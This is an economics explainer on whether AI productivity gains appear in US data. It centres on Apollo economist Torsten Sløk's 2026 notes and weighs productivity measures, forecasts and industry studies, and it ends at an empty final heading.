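# Torsten Sløk on whether AI productivity gains appear in the data

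## Who Torsten Sløk is and how productivity is measured

Torsten Sløk, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo Global Management, has said repeatedly in 2026 that national statistics do not yet show artificial intelligence making the American economy more productive. "AI is everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data," he wrote on February 14, in a note that Fortune (2026) reported the same day. When he discussed AI with the economist Laurence Kotlikoff in November, he was hopeful about the technology but still saw no sign of it in national labor productivity or employment, according to Kotlikoff's *Torsten Slok Is Cautiously Bullish On AI* (2026).

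### Sløk, the Daily Spark and Apollo

Sløk is Danish, and Apollo prints his name as "Slok". He studied in Copenhagen and at Princeton and worked at the International Monetary Fund and the OECD, according to Apollo's biography page, *Torsten Slok*. He then spent 15 years at Deutsche Bank and was its chief economist when he left, as Bloomberg's *Torsten Slok Leaving Deutsche Bank for Alternative Investment Firm* (2020) reported. He next joined Apollo. The charts he sent out every week at Deutsche Bank earned him the nickname "chart guru", according to a marketing page from the fund manager SKAGEN Funds.

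Apollo publishes *The Daily Spark* (2026) every day, usually as one or two charts with a few sentences of comment, often ending in a line that starts "The bottom line is". The subjects range widely. One note in November 2026 reported in two sentences that half of Italians and Spaniards aged 25 to 34 live with their parents, and another that month used visits to the Statue of Liberty as a gauge of household spending. Apollo carries the series on its public site and on its pages for institutional investors and "wealth professionals", its term for advisers who manage individuals' savings. A disclaimer under the notes says that the opinions do not necessarily reflect Apollo's. The short format leaves little room to explain methods, so a reader who wants to judge a claim about productivity has to go to the data series behind the chart.

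Apollo has money at stake in the answer. Credit, meaning loans and bonds, made up $723 billion of the $908 billion it managed in September 2025, according to Alternative Credit Investor's *Credit drives Apollo's "record" Q3 performance* (2025). On Apollo's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), management listed data centers among the things the company is in business to finance. In January, Apollo (2026) announced $3.5 billion for a fund that buys data center equipment, including Nvidia chips, and leases it to Elon Musk's company xAI. In June, Apollo (2026) announced it was leading a $35 billion financing with the investment firm Blackstone for a platform of the chipmaker Broadcom, which will first supply computing capacity to the AI developer Anthropic. An Apollo partner, Jamshid Ehsani, called AI computing "one of the most compelling new asset classes in finance".

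These interests could bias Sløk's judgment in either direction, or not at all. A firm that lends against AI chips would like investors to believe in AI, so a note that finds no trace of AI in the productivity figures works against its interests. But a lender collects fixed payments instead of a share of the profits, and it competes with the stock market for savings, so it can benefit from doubts about AI shares. Sløk made roughly that case for bonds on November 20, 2026. He wrote that high-quality corporate bonds yielded about 6%, while the expected earnings of S&P 500 companies were about 4.5% of their share prices, and that with "the AI trade wobbling" the bonds looked like the better bargain. Readers can guard against bias by checking his charts against public data, which anyone can download for productivity.

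### Measured output and what AI can do

Sløk's claim is about measured output. No demonstration of what AI models can do would refute it, because a model can be very good at a job and still barely change national output per hour. Ernie Tedeschi, chief economist at the payments company Stripe, similarly says in Axios' *Productivity is booming — but AI may not be the reason* (2026) that AI may be producing large gains in some sectors without driving the national figures.

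Time saved with AI shows up in productivity statistics only if the worker uses it to produce more measured output or the employer pays for fewer hours, and often neither happens. Bove (2026) describes three studies in *Employees using AI are working faster, but the economy isn't more efficient*. In research from the London School of Economics, AI saved some employees as much as a working day a week. In a Harvard Business Review study, 200 employees at an American technology company also saved time on their tasks, but they tended to fill it with other work and mostly ended up working longer. In an Atlanta Fed survey, about 750 executives reported larger productivity gains from AI than researchers could find in indicators such as company revenue.

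A productivity gain from AI can also be too small to stand out in national data. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI lets a tenth of the workforce produce 10% more. If those workers are otherwise average, national output gets a one-time rise of about 1%. Spread over three years, that is a third of a percentage point a year, in a series whose quarterly readings can swing by several points. An economist looking at the national chart could easily miss a gain of that size, even though it would be worth a great deal of money.

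### Three measures of productivity

The best-known measure is labor productivity, which is output per hour worked, adjusted for inflation. The federal Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes it every quarter. The most commonly cited figure covers businesses outside farming, according to RAND, a policy research organization. Klein (2026) points out in *AI, Productivity, and Rates* that labor productivity combines three separate estimates (spending and incomes in dollars, prices, and hours), each open to error and later revision.

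Output per hour can rise without anyone becoming more efficient. Klein notes that this can happen when workers gain experience or schooling, get more and better machines, or push themselves harder, or when imported inputs become cheaper. Economists call it capital deepening when the cause is more equipment per hour worked. In Bove's example, a builder who swaps a shovel for a mechanical excavator moves more earth per hour, but the increase requires spending money on the excavator.

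Total factor productivity, or TFP, accounts for that cost. It is the part of output growth that remains after economists subtract the growth of labor and capital. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes an annual TFP series, and the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a quarterly one. In Apollo's *No Signs of AI in the Productivity Data*, Sløk defines TFP as the output an economy gets from a given quantity of labor and capital.

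One weakness of TFP is that it rises whenever firms work their existing staff and machines harder. If a factory adds a night shift, its output goes up while its stock of machines stays the same, and some of the increase can end up in TFP although nobody has invented anything. The San Francisco Fed therefore publishes a second quarterly series, utilization-adjusted TFP, which removes estimated changes in how hard people work and how many hours a week the equipment runs. Fernald (2014) set out the method in *A Quarterly, Utilization-Adjusted Series on Total Factor Productivity*. According to the bank's data page, *Total Factor Productivity*, the quarterly figures are not corrected for imperfect competition or for shifts of resources between firms. Effort is also hard to observe, so the adjustment adds another estimate to the calculation.

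### How the measures fit together

To calculate TFP, economists assume a formula that turns inputs into output. A common one is

Y = A · K^α · (q · H)^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is capital, H is hours worked, q is the average skill of the people working them, and A is TFP. The exponent α is the weight on capital, and economists usually set it to capital's share of national income. In growth rates the multiplication becomes addition. Output growth equals TFP growth, plus α times the growth of capital, plus (1−α) times the combined growth of hours and skills. Taking the growth of hours away from both sides gives the growth-accounting identity:

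**labor productivity growth = TFP growth + capital share × growth of capital per hour + contribution of worker skills**

Statisticians can estimate everything here except TFP, which they calculate by subtraction. Any mistake in measuring output, hours or capital therefore ends up in TFP. That is one reason not to treat TFP as a direct measure of technology, and the economist Noah Smith insists on distinguishing the two in Noahpinion's *Answering the techno-pessimists, part 3*.

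The figures below are invented. They describe one economy in one year, with a capital share of 0.35.

| Step | Percent |
|---|---|
| Growth of output | 2.5 |
| less growth of hours worked | 0.1 |
| **Labor productivity growth** | **2.4** |
| less capital deepening (0.35 × 3.5% growth of capital per hour) | 1.2 |
| less contribution of worker skills | 0.2 |
| **TFP growth** | **1.0** |
| less harder use of existing workers and equipment | 0.6 |
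| **Utilization-adjusted TFP growth** | **0.4** |

An economist could correctly call this a strong year by citing the 2.4% or a weak one by citing the 0.4%. The two measures also diverged in American data for the year to mid-2026, when output per hour grew by about 2% and adjusted TFP fell by about 0.4%, according to the San Francisco Fed.

The gap matters because growth that comes from buying equipment lasts only as long as firms keep buying it. Suppose the investment boom in the invented economy fades, so that capital per hour grows by 1% a year instead of 3.5%, and firms can't work their people and machines any harder. Capital deepening then adds only 0.35 points. With skills and adjusted TFP growing as before, labor productivity growth drops from 2.4% to just under 1%.

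AI makes choosing a productivity measure harder than usual because so much AI investment goes into buildings and chips. The St. Louis Fed notes that new data centers add to capital and so could raise labor productivity, but that their effect on TFP is uncertain and depends on how fast output grows relative to the capital stock. A half-used data center lowers measured TFP because its cost counts as an input before it produces much output. Weak TFP is therefore consistent both with AI that does little and with AI that companies have paid for but not yet fully used.

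These measures also don't show what caused a change in productivity. Sløk's position depends on separating faster productivity growth from its cause. He can accept that output per hour has grown faster and still deny that anyone has traced the improvement to AI.

### Solow's remark and the computer precedent

Sløk adapted a line that the economist Robert Solow wrote in 1987: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American companies had been spending heavily on information technology for years, but productivity growth had stayed slow. His remark became known as the Solow paradox. Solow had also worked out the subtraction behind TFP in the 1950s, and economists still call the result the Solow residual.

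Productivity growth then picked up, but this computer boom came late and lasted less than a decade. Output per hour in American business grew by 3.3% a year from 1996 to 2004 and by only 1.5% a year from 2005 to 2022, according to the San Francisco Fed's *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (2026). Output per hour doubles in about 21 years at the faster rate and in about 47 years at the slower one.

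People living through the fast productivity growth of the mid-1990s could not be sure it had begun. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) tests this with a statistical model that estimates the probability that the economy is in a period of high rather than low productivity growth. With all the data up to 2025, the model places the mid-1990s clearly in a high-growth period. With data only through the end of 1997, the probabilities were rising but inconclusive, and labor productivity gave a more hopeful signal than TFP. Even this overstates what forecasters could have known in 1997, because the test uses revised figures and they had only the first estimates.

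This is the best historical reason not to read too much into the data if AI doesn't show up in it. But it is a single precedent, and people remember it because the boom arrived. The 1987 chart would have looked just as flat if the technology had gone on to disappoint.

### The J-curve

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson have a theory of why the delay happens. They call it the productivity J-curve, after the shape of a line that dips before it climbs. Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn't Technology Sped Up Productivity?* explains that a company adopting a major new technology has to buy the equipment, redesign its processes, train its staff, fix its software, and wait while its managers learn what the new tools are good for. All of this is investment, because the company pays now for a benefit later. National statisticians count the hours that go into this work, but they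 mostly do not count the reorganized company as something the economy has produced.

A hypothetical firm has 100 employees who make 100 units a year. It moves ten of them to redesigning the work around AI, and output falls to 90. Total hours have not changed, so measured productivity falls 10%, even though the ten were building something useful. The next year they return to their old jobs, the new system works, and the firm makes 115 units, so measured productivity rises 28%. That overstates the improvement, because part of the rise only makes up for the previous year's fall and the statistics never counted the redesign as an input. Across a whole economy, measured TFP is too low while this uncounted investment is growing faster than ordinary investment, and too high later, when the benefits arrive.

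The three economists estimate that national statistics missed about 0.55% of output in 2017 because of such spending on AI. They also point out that steam took nearly 50 years to show up in American productivity. About 25 years of slow productivity growth accompanied the electric motor and the internal combustion engine, before the growth rate doubled for a decade from 1915.

Those dates also weaken the theory, because if the wait can last 25 or 50 years, no productivity figure from 2026 can count against it. There is also no agreed date for when the wait began. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson were writing in 2018, about an earlier generation of AI, and already thought that large effects might be close. Evidence that companies are putting uncounted effort into reorganization would support the theory more than another quarter of weak TFP would, since weak TFP fits the theory no better than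 it fits the possibility that AI does little for productivity.

In Apollo's *Waiting for the AI J-Curve*, Sløk said that AI might need time to show up in the data, then added, "Maybe not." He thought the outcome would depend on how much value AI creates, and he pointed to the fierce competition among companies that build large language models.

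## Up to February 2026: from an expected boom to no sign in the data

In June 2025 Sløk expected AI to raise American productivity soon. His evidence was a Census Bureau survey of 1.2 million firms, conducted every two weeks, on whether a business had used AI to help produce goods or services. Nine percent said yes, and the share was rising. In Apollo's *Productivity Gains Are Coming*, he wrote that this trend "increases the likelihood of a rise in productivity over the coming quarters". On June 24 the economist Brad DeLong quoted the note in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology* and asked, "But by how much?" Sløk had not estimated the size of the rise, so it is hard to say what result would have proved him wrong.

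### Signs of slower adoption

Sløk's forecast depended on more firms adopting AI, but by autumn he was reporting that adoption had slowed. In a September 2025 note, quoted in the legal research blog beSpacific's *AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies*, he used the same Census survey to show AI use declining among companies with more than 250 employees. ITPro's *Large enterprises could be wavering on AI adoption* called the decline small and perhaps temporary. By late November, in Apollo's *AI Adoption Rates Starting to Flatten Out*, he was reporting that adoption was leveling off among firms of every size. He added spending records from Ramp, a corporate card company whose index covers more than 40,000 American businesses.

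Later figures make the slowdown look minor. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, found that the Census adoption rate had grown by 68% in the year to September 2025. In a separate survey of individuals, about 41% were using generative AI for work by November, and the strongest growth had come in the latest quarter. The Census figure for the end of the year was about 18% of firms, but it can't be compared with Sløk's 9% because the Census Bureau broadened its question in November, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). Each point on Sløk's Census chart averaged six surveys, or about three months of answers, and he seems to have mistaken a pause for a change in the trend.

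### The January 2026 chart book

Despite the slowdown, Sløk still thought in Apollo's *Quantifying the Productivity Gains from AI* that the economy was in "the early stages of a boom in labor productivity", though he called the academic papers inconclusive. He was unsure how large the national effect would be, but thought the effects were already clear in a few areas, including software for managing web content and for automating routine office work.

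The note introduced a chart book whose file is dated January 28, 2026. Todor Kostov (2026) wrote on February 1 that the chart book had come out that week, in *Quantifying the Productivity Gains from AI*, a post on a forum for British investment professionals.

The charts gave less reason for optimism than the note. In *Quantifying the productivity gains from AI adoption*, Slok, Shah and Galwankar (2026) showed that workplace use of generative AI had not risen much between August 2024 and August 2025. They also plotted the time that workers said AI saved them, as a share of all hours worked. It was 1.4% in November 2024, then 1.6%, 1.8% and, in August 2025, 1.7%. They asked in their heading whether productivity gains were flattening, but a fall of 0.1 percentage points between two surveys is too small to tell. The data also ended in August, just before the pickup that Allen found.

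Two other charts supported the optimism. One divided labor productivity growth since 1975 into capital deepening, worker skills and TFP, with the caption "TFP growth follows capital deepening". If that pattern holds, efficiency gains would follow the current spending on data centers. The other showed that productivity had grown faster, compared with its earlier trend, in industries where workers reported saving more time with AI. That comparison came from *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, a St. Louis Fed post by Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025), who stress that it does not show AI caused the faster growth.

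### The note of February 14

Seventeen days after the date on the chart book, Sløk published the note saying that AI is everywhere except in the data. Little new evidence explains the change of tone. The note repeated the January table of academic forecasts and added one row, from the St. Louis Fed, that was more favorable to AI than any other. The official data had also shifted toward higher productivity, since days earlier the Labor Department had cut its estimate of the jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, as Ma (2026) reported in *AI is everywhere except in the data*. Producing the same output with fewer workers means higher productivity.

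The January note was a forecast and the February one described the data so far, so he could hold both views. But his "Maybe not" about the J-curve shows that he had also become less sure of the forecast.

His first claim was that AI did not appear in the data on employment, productivity or inflation. The note had no chart of any of the three. One study in his table had found faint signs of an effect on employment. In *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, a report from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, Arnon (2025) sorted jobs by how much of the work AI could do. In jobs that AI could do entirely, employment fell sharply in 2024 and ended up 0.75% below its 2021 level. These jobs are only about 1% of all employment, so a fall of that size would not show up in the national total. Sløk can therefore be right about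 the totals while AI is already affecting some occupations.

He also saw no sign of AI in profit margins or earnings expectations among the S&P 493, the S&P 500 companies other than Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Nvidia and Tesla. Profits are a useful second check because they don't depend on the government's estimates of output and hours. But a real productivity gain may not show up in profits, since a company that cuts costs with AI may have to pass the savings on to customers.

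Sløk's third argument was about prices. In the 1980s, he wrote, computer makers could charge monopoly prices until rivals caught up, as textbook finance theory predicts. Competition among language model developers was instead pushing the price for users toward zero. He concluded that the economic value of AI would have to come from how other industries use it. This is a good reason to doubt that AI developers will earn large profits, but a weak one to doubt that productivity will rise, because cheap models leave more of the gain with the firms that use them and encourage those firms to try them.

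Sløk ended by predicting that, after three years of ChatGPT and no sign of AI in the data, AI would probably be "labor enhancing in some sectors rather than labor replacing in all sectors". The lack of any sign counts against rapid replacement everywhere, which would have shown up in employment. But it is not evidence that AI enhances labor, because workers who get more done should raise measured productivity, and he had just said that productivity showed no effect. The evidence for gains in some sectors was in the January chart book.

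### The forecasts behind the note

Sløk called the academic literature inconclusive and attached a table of seven studies, Apollo's *Academic studies inconclusive about the impact of AI on productivity* (2026). Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, made the lowest forecast. The economist Antonin Bergeaud, who expects workers and capital to move toward the most productive firms, made the highest long-run forecast. The table below omits the three other long-run forecasts, which range from 0.2 to 0.5 points a year, and a St. Louis Fed estimate of the gain up to 2024. Ma's report on the note added a forecast from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the effects of federal policy for Congress.

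| Forecast | Added growth, percentage points a year | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 | 0.7% over 10 years |
| CBO | 0.1 | 1% by 2036 |
| Penn Wharton | 0.1–0.2 at its peak | 1.5% by 2035, 3% by 2055 |
| Bergeaud | 0.3–0.6 | 6–12% over 10–20 years |

Sources report Acemoglu's figure differently. Rogelberg (2026), in *Thousands of CEOs just admitted AI had no impact on employment*, gives it as 0.5% over the decade. "I don't think we should belittle 0.5% in 10 years," Acemoglu said, though he found it disappointing compared with the industry's promises. The CBO's own summary of its outlook (2026) gives no number for AI but lists wider adoption among the reasons it expects faster productivity growth.

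The Penn Wharton forecast shows how economists arrive at such small numbers. Arnon uses a formula from Acemoglu:

**long-run gain in TFP = share of GDP in tasks that AI affects × cost saving on those tasks**

Arnon estimates that generative AI could affect 40% of the economy and assumes that companies will find it worthwhile to automate 23% of that, or about 9% of GDP. Studies of AI at work suggest an average saving of about 25% on labor costs. If labor accounts for 60% of the cost of these tasks (a round figure chosen here for illustration), the total saving is 15% of their cost, or about 1.4% of GDP. Arnon expects the automated share to rise to about 15% of GDP and the labor saving to 40%. With the same 60%, the gain is 3.6%, close to the 3.7% that Arnon projects for 2075.

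Acemoglu uses the same formula, in which the result is proportional to the share of the economy exposed to AI. He gets a lower number partly because he counts only 20% of the economy as exposed. He leaves out tasks where AI could do between 50% and 90% of the work, and Arnon argues that he did so because he misread the scores in an earlier study.

Both forecasts could be too low. Arnon's formula leaves out new products and any effect of AI on the pace of invention, which are the ways a technology could produce a boom. The cost savings come from trials of tools such as ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4 and early versions of GitHub Copilot, which were far weaker than the AI agents of 2026.

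The St. Louis Fed row that Sløk added in February gives a total gain of 1.1% between 2022 and 2024, although it sits in a column of annual figures. The number matches one in the St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025). Its economists asked workers in November 2024 how many more hours they would have needed the previous week without AI. The answers implied a saving of 1.4% of all hours worked, and the economists used a standard model of the economy to convert this into a productivity gain of 1.1%. They warned that official statistics might miss the gain if workers kept the saved time for themselves.

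Rogelberg's account of Sløk's list gives a different St. Louis Fed figure, 1.9%, which includes anything that raised productivity after 2022, not just AI. Bick and colleagues calculated it from output per hour, which grew by 1.43% a year from 2015 to 2019 and by 2.16% a year from late 2022 to mid-2025. The difference adds up to about 1.9% over two and a half years. Tsipursky reports in *AI productivity is finally hitting the real economy* that Bick and colleagues' estimate for AI alone was 1.3% since the release of ChatGPT.

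The studies in Sløk's table therefore give different estimates for the present as well as the future. If workers reported their time savings accurately, by late 2024 AI had already made possible a larger gain than Acemoglu expects in a decade. Arnon estimates that AI added only 0.01 points to TFP growth in 2025, because most businesses were not yet using the tools.

Sløk's list also leaves out some of the most optimistic forecasts. Cunningham (2025) compiled a longer list, which includes a 2023 estimate by Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of Goldman Sachs that AI could add just under 1.5 percentage points a year to American labor productivity growth for ten years once adoption is widespread. It also includes a 2025 OECD study with a range of 0.4 to 1.3 points.

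### Dean Baker and share prices

In *AI Is Hiding from the Productivity Data*, the economist Dean Baker used Sløk's list to argue that AI shares are in a bubble. He thinks current share prices make sense only if productivity grows by 4% to 5% a year or profits take a much larger part of national income from wages. Productivity growth in recent years has been 1.5% to 2%, and even the top of Bergeaud's range would raise it only to about 2.6%.

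Even with the missing forecasts included, growth would be too low to justify share prices by Baker's argument. Adding Goldman's 1.5 points to the best recent growth gives 3.5%, below the 4% to 5% that Baker says is required. That requirement is the weaker part of the argument, because Baker doesn't derive it in the article. It depends on what returns shareholders will accept and how much American companies earn abroad. The argument is also about share prices, and AI could be worth a great deal to the economy even if growth fell well short of 4%.

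### How large an effect would have to be

If AI added 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to annual growth, as Penn Wharton forecasts, output would be only 0.3% to 0.6% higher after three years. The forecast implied an even smaller effect by early 2026, because Arnon does not expect a boost of that size until about 2027 and puts the peak in 2032. So anyone who fully accepted the forecast would have expected no visible effect in the data in February 2026.

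Productivity growth ordinarily varies by much more than this. Fortune (2026) reports that it rose from 1.6% in 2023 to 2.3% in 2024, a change of 0.7 points. Data revisions can also have a larger effect. The Labor Department's cut to 2025 job gains removed about 400,000 jobs from a total of roughly 159 million. If output is unchanged, that alone raises growth in output per worker by about a quarter of a point, more than AI adds in any year of Penn Wharton's estimates.

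By a rough calculation, AI would have to add about 1.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth to stand out in three years of data, or roughly 3.5% to output over that period. This assumes that growth in a typical year differs from its trend by one point for reasons unrelated to AI. Averaged over three years, the typical gap shrinks to about 0.6 points (1 divided by the square root of 3), and economists usually want an effect to be about twice the typical gap before they treat it as real. The same method gives the number of years each forecast effect would take to stand out if it began at once and stayed constant.

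| Forecast | Added growth, points a year | Added output after three years | Years needed to stand out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 | 0.2% | about 800 |
| CBO | 0.1 | 0.3% | 400 |
| Penn Wharton, at its peak | 0.2 | 0.6% | 100 |
| Bergeaud, top of range | 0.6 | 1.8% | 11 |
| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 | 4.5% | 2 |

The real waits would be longer, because nobody knows what the trend would have been without AI. National productivity data alone will probably never confirm or refute the smaller forecasts.

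The lack of any sign of AI in the data in February 2026 was therefore evidence against the view that a boom on Goldman's scale had begun three years earlier. It also weakened Sløk's suggestion of June 2025 that gains would come within quarters, unless he meant small ones. But it did not refute Goldman's forecast, whose period begins only once adoption is widespread, and the data could not distinguish a small effect from none.

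That month, the Kansas City Fed reported that output per hour had been above its pre-pandemic trend and had risen further above it since late 2022, although a few industries accounted for most of the gains. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson thought AI was already contributing. But productivity growth can exceed its trend without new technology. Since 1950, output has grown at least two percentage points faster than employment in nearly a third of years, according to The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*.

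## February to November 2026: output per hour rises while total factor productivity barely grows

The day after Sløk's February note, Erik Brynjolfsson argued the opposite in a Financial Times article headlined "The AI productivity take-off is finally visible". He relied on the Labor Department's downward revision of job gains for 2025. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports that the revised total was 181,000, compared with 1.46 million in 2024. Output had kept growing at a healthy pace, and Brynjolfsson calculated that productivity had risen by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double its 1.4% average over the past decade. He concluded that the country was moving from the investment phase of the J-curve to a "harvest phase".

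Brynjolfsson warned that only several more periods of sustained growth would confirm a trend. The job revision added only about a quarter of a percentage point to productivity growth, so by his method 2025 would have looked strong even with the old job count.

Other economists changed their minds over the next few weeks. Alex Imas, who keeps an online review of the research, had written that the gains found in studies of particular tasks and firms had not reached the national statistics. In March, he added in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that the newest figures did show signs of AI, though he did not consider them conclusive. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who had also been skeptical, adopted Brynjolfsson's view that month.

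Furman's figures also suggest that productivity growth had picked up from its 2010s pace before generative AI arrived. By his count, output per hour grew by 2.5% a year over the two years to the end of 2025, and by 2.2% a year over the six years since the end of 2019. That implies growth of about 2% a year in the first four of those six years, three of which came before ChatGPT, and a rise of about half a point since then.

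Daniel Rock, Brynjolfsson's co-author on the J-curve, thinks the AI gains in today's statistics probably come from the machine learning of the 2010s and that generative AI is still too new to show up, according to *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*. This explanation fits the timing, and if it is correct, Sløk could be right about ChatGPT and its successors even though older kinds of AI have begun to raise productivity.

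### The two measures diverge

Output per hour has kept growing faster than it did in the 2010s. In July, Ernie Tedeschi of Stripe put the growth at 2.5% over the past year, compared with 1.6% a year over the past 20 years, Axios reported. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published similar figures in *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. CSIS economist Philip Luck found growth of 2.4% a year since 2022, compared with about 1.3% a year from 2013 to 2019.

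Output per hour grew even faster in the latest quarter, the third of 2026, at an annual rate of 3.6%, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). But a single quarter is a poor guide, and the increase over the full year to the third quarter was 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is faster than in the 2010s but slower than the growth that persuaded Brynjolfsson and Furman.

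According to CSIS, the San Francisco Fed's utilization-adjusted measure of total factor productivity (TFP) rose by 0.07% over the four quarters to early 2026, while output per hour rose by about 2.5%. The bank's later figures show that adjusted TFP fell by about 0.4% in the year to mid-2026.

Sløk's October Apollo note on TFP was titled *No Signs of AI in the Productivity Data*, which fits the San Francisco Fed's figures. In November he told Kotlikoff that he saw no sign of AI in labor productivity either. Output per hour was growing faster by then, so whether that claim is right depends on what caused the faster growth.

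### Explanations other than AI

Luck attributes this to companies adding far fewer hours of work. Labor input grew about 1.3 percentage points a year more slowly than in 2013–2019, while output growth hardly changed. During the internet boom, output growth rose from a norm of about 3% a year to about 5% between 1995 and 2000. Luck thinks the recent pattern looks more like the recovery after 2009, when productivity rose because employers were cutting back on labor.

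He attributes the slowdown in hours to labor hoarding. Many firms kept more workers than they needed through 2020 and 2021 and have since let the surplus shrink. Growth in hours slowed most after 2022 in the industries that had held on to the most workers. If hoarding is the main cause, the productivity gains will end when the surplus is gone. The cause matters for federal budget forecasts because the CBO now assumes that AI will raise productivity. Luck estimates that the government would borrow about $2.2 trillion more over ten years if the part of the productivity speedup that came from slow hiring fully reversed.

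Slow growth in hours doesn't rule out AI, since a firm that automates work also produces the same output with fewer hours. Luck checked this with six measures of how exposed each industry is to AI, including one built from about two million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. None predicted which industries had cut back on hours or where productivity growth had sped up. But his industry productivity data end in 2024, and AI tools have improved a great deal since. Labor hoarding also becomes a less convincing explanation over time, because firms can shed surplus workers only once, and output per hour was still growing by about 2% a year nearly five years after the end of 2021.

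Economists at the San Francisco Fed give more weight to the possibility that AI investment is giving workers better tools, which would raise output per hour without raising TFP. With data up to the end of 2025, their statistical model gives a 57% probability that the economy is in a period of high growth if they use labor productivity, and 21% if they use TFP. They don't consider either figure strong evidence, but they are cautiously optimistic because labor productivity also pulled ahead of TFP around mid-1996, early in the computer boom.

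Luck finds that capital growth has also slowed since the 2010s. Despite the apparent contradiction, Luck and the San Francisco Fed can both be right, because output per hour depends on capital per hour, which grows faster when growth in hours slows more than growth in capital. But then slow hiring would explain much of the capital deepening, and AI investment would explain less of it.

Tedeschi thinks companies are getting more out of equipment they already own. His examples are longer factory runs, fuller hotels, and heavier use of servers and AI chips. The chip example overlaps with AI as an explanation, since AI chips run more when people use more AI. He told Axios that AI was "part of the story" of higher productivity growth.

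Federal Reserve Board economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far and that the recent pickup mostly began before generative AI spread. They note that most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. The economists expect large and lasting effects eventually.

The timing is good evidence that generative AI was not the original cause, and it doesn't depend on estimates of capital or effort. It is weaker evidence about 2026, because the causes of growth can change while the rate stays the same. AI could have started to contribute just as the effects of the pandemic were fading.

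### Evidence from industries

If AI is raising productivity, the industries that use it most should be improving most. The Kansas City Fed tested this by comparing output per hour in each industry with the share of its firms that told the Census Bureau they used AI. From late 2023 to mid-2025, an industry where AI use was 10 percentage points higher typically had productivity growth about 2 points a year faster. Differences in AI use could account for 19% of the variation in growth between industries, but only 3% of the variation in how much each industry had added to the national pickup in productivity growth since the 2010s. Manufacturing's contribution rose more than the information sector's, although fewer manufacturers reported using AI.

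The 3% figure is more useful here, even though it also reflects the size of each industry. Tedeschi found that industries with high AI use were already growing faster before the pandemic, so simply comparing growth rates attributes to AI an advantage they already had. Comparing changes in growth since the 2010s removes most of that problem. The Economic Innovation Group, a research organization, made the same kind of comparison in *Understanding AI and Productivity* and called its results mixed. Industries with more AI had sped up more, but the link was uncertain.

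A study from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, the agency that calculates GDP, is more favorable to AI. In *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, Highfill and Samuels (2026) used data on 61 private industries from 1998 to 2023. They classed industries as AI-intensive if they belonged to a sector in the top quarter for AI use in 2022. They then compared the change in productivity growth in these industries in 2022 and 2023 with the change in the others. This method, called difference-in-differences, cancels out anything that affects all industries equally. AI intensity was associated with TFP growth about 2.1 percentage points a year higher and labor productivity growth 1.3 points higher.

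The averages behind these estimates, in percent a year, are less impressive:

| | 1998–2021 | 2022–2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFP, AI-intensive industries | 0.7 | 2.0 | +1.3 |
| TFP, other industries | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.9 |
| Labor productivity, AI-intensive industries | 2.9 | 3.0 | +0.1 |
| Labor productivity, other industries | 1.2 | 0.0 | −1.2 |

Labor productivity in the AI-intensive industries grew hardly any faster than before. Nearly all of the 1.3-point difference comes from a slump in the other industries. If the cause of that slump affected construction and transport more than software and consulting, the method would wrongly attribute the difference to AI.

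Highfill and Samuels also tried a model that sorts industries by their AI use in 2018. The only change to the AI-intensive group was that finance replaced education, but the estimates shrank to 0.9 points for TFP and about half a point for labor productivity, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero. Their main result is weak evidence because it depends on one sector, and they call it preliminary. It is also limited as evidence about generative AI, because ChatGPT came out in late 2022 and only about 5% of companies used any kind of AI that year.

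More recent figures come from the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026). The information sector includes publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data centers. Its output per worker rose by 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, against 2.2% for the whole economy. The sector's growth has averaged 7.7% a year since 2010, so the latest rise is about 6 percentage points above average.

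The sector employs only 1.8% of workers but produces a larger share of GDP. If that share is 5% (an illustrative round figure), the unusual growth would have added about 0.3 percentage points to national growth in output per worker. That would be about a third of the amount by which national growth exceeded its average since 2010. Stephen Brown of the research firm Capital Economics had already noted in February that output in information and communication technology was rising while employment fell, and he concluded that AI was making "a large contribution to productivity growth".

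The information sector sells AI as well as using it. AI developers now account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output, according to Carollo and colleagues. A company that opens a data center and rents out the computers can greatly increase its output per worker even if none of its customers become more efficient. Sløk argued in February that AI's economic value would have to come from the other industries that use it, and growth in the information sector can't show whether that is happening.

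### Whether TFP is the right test

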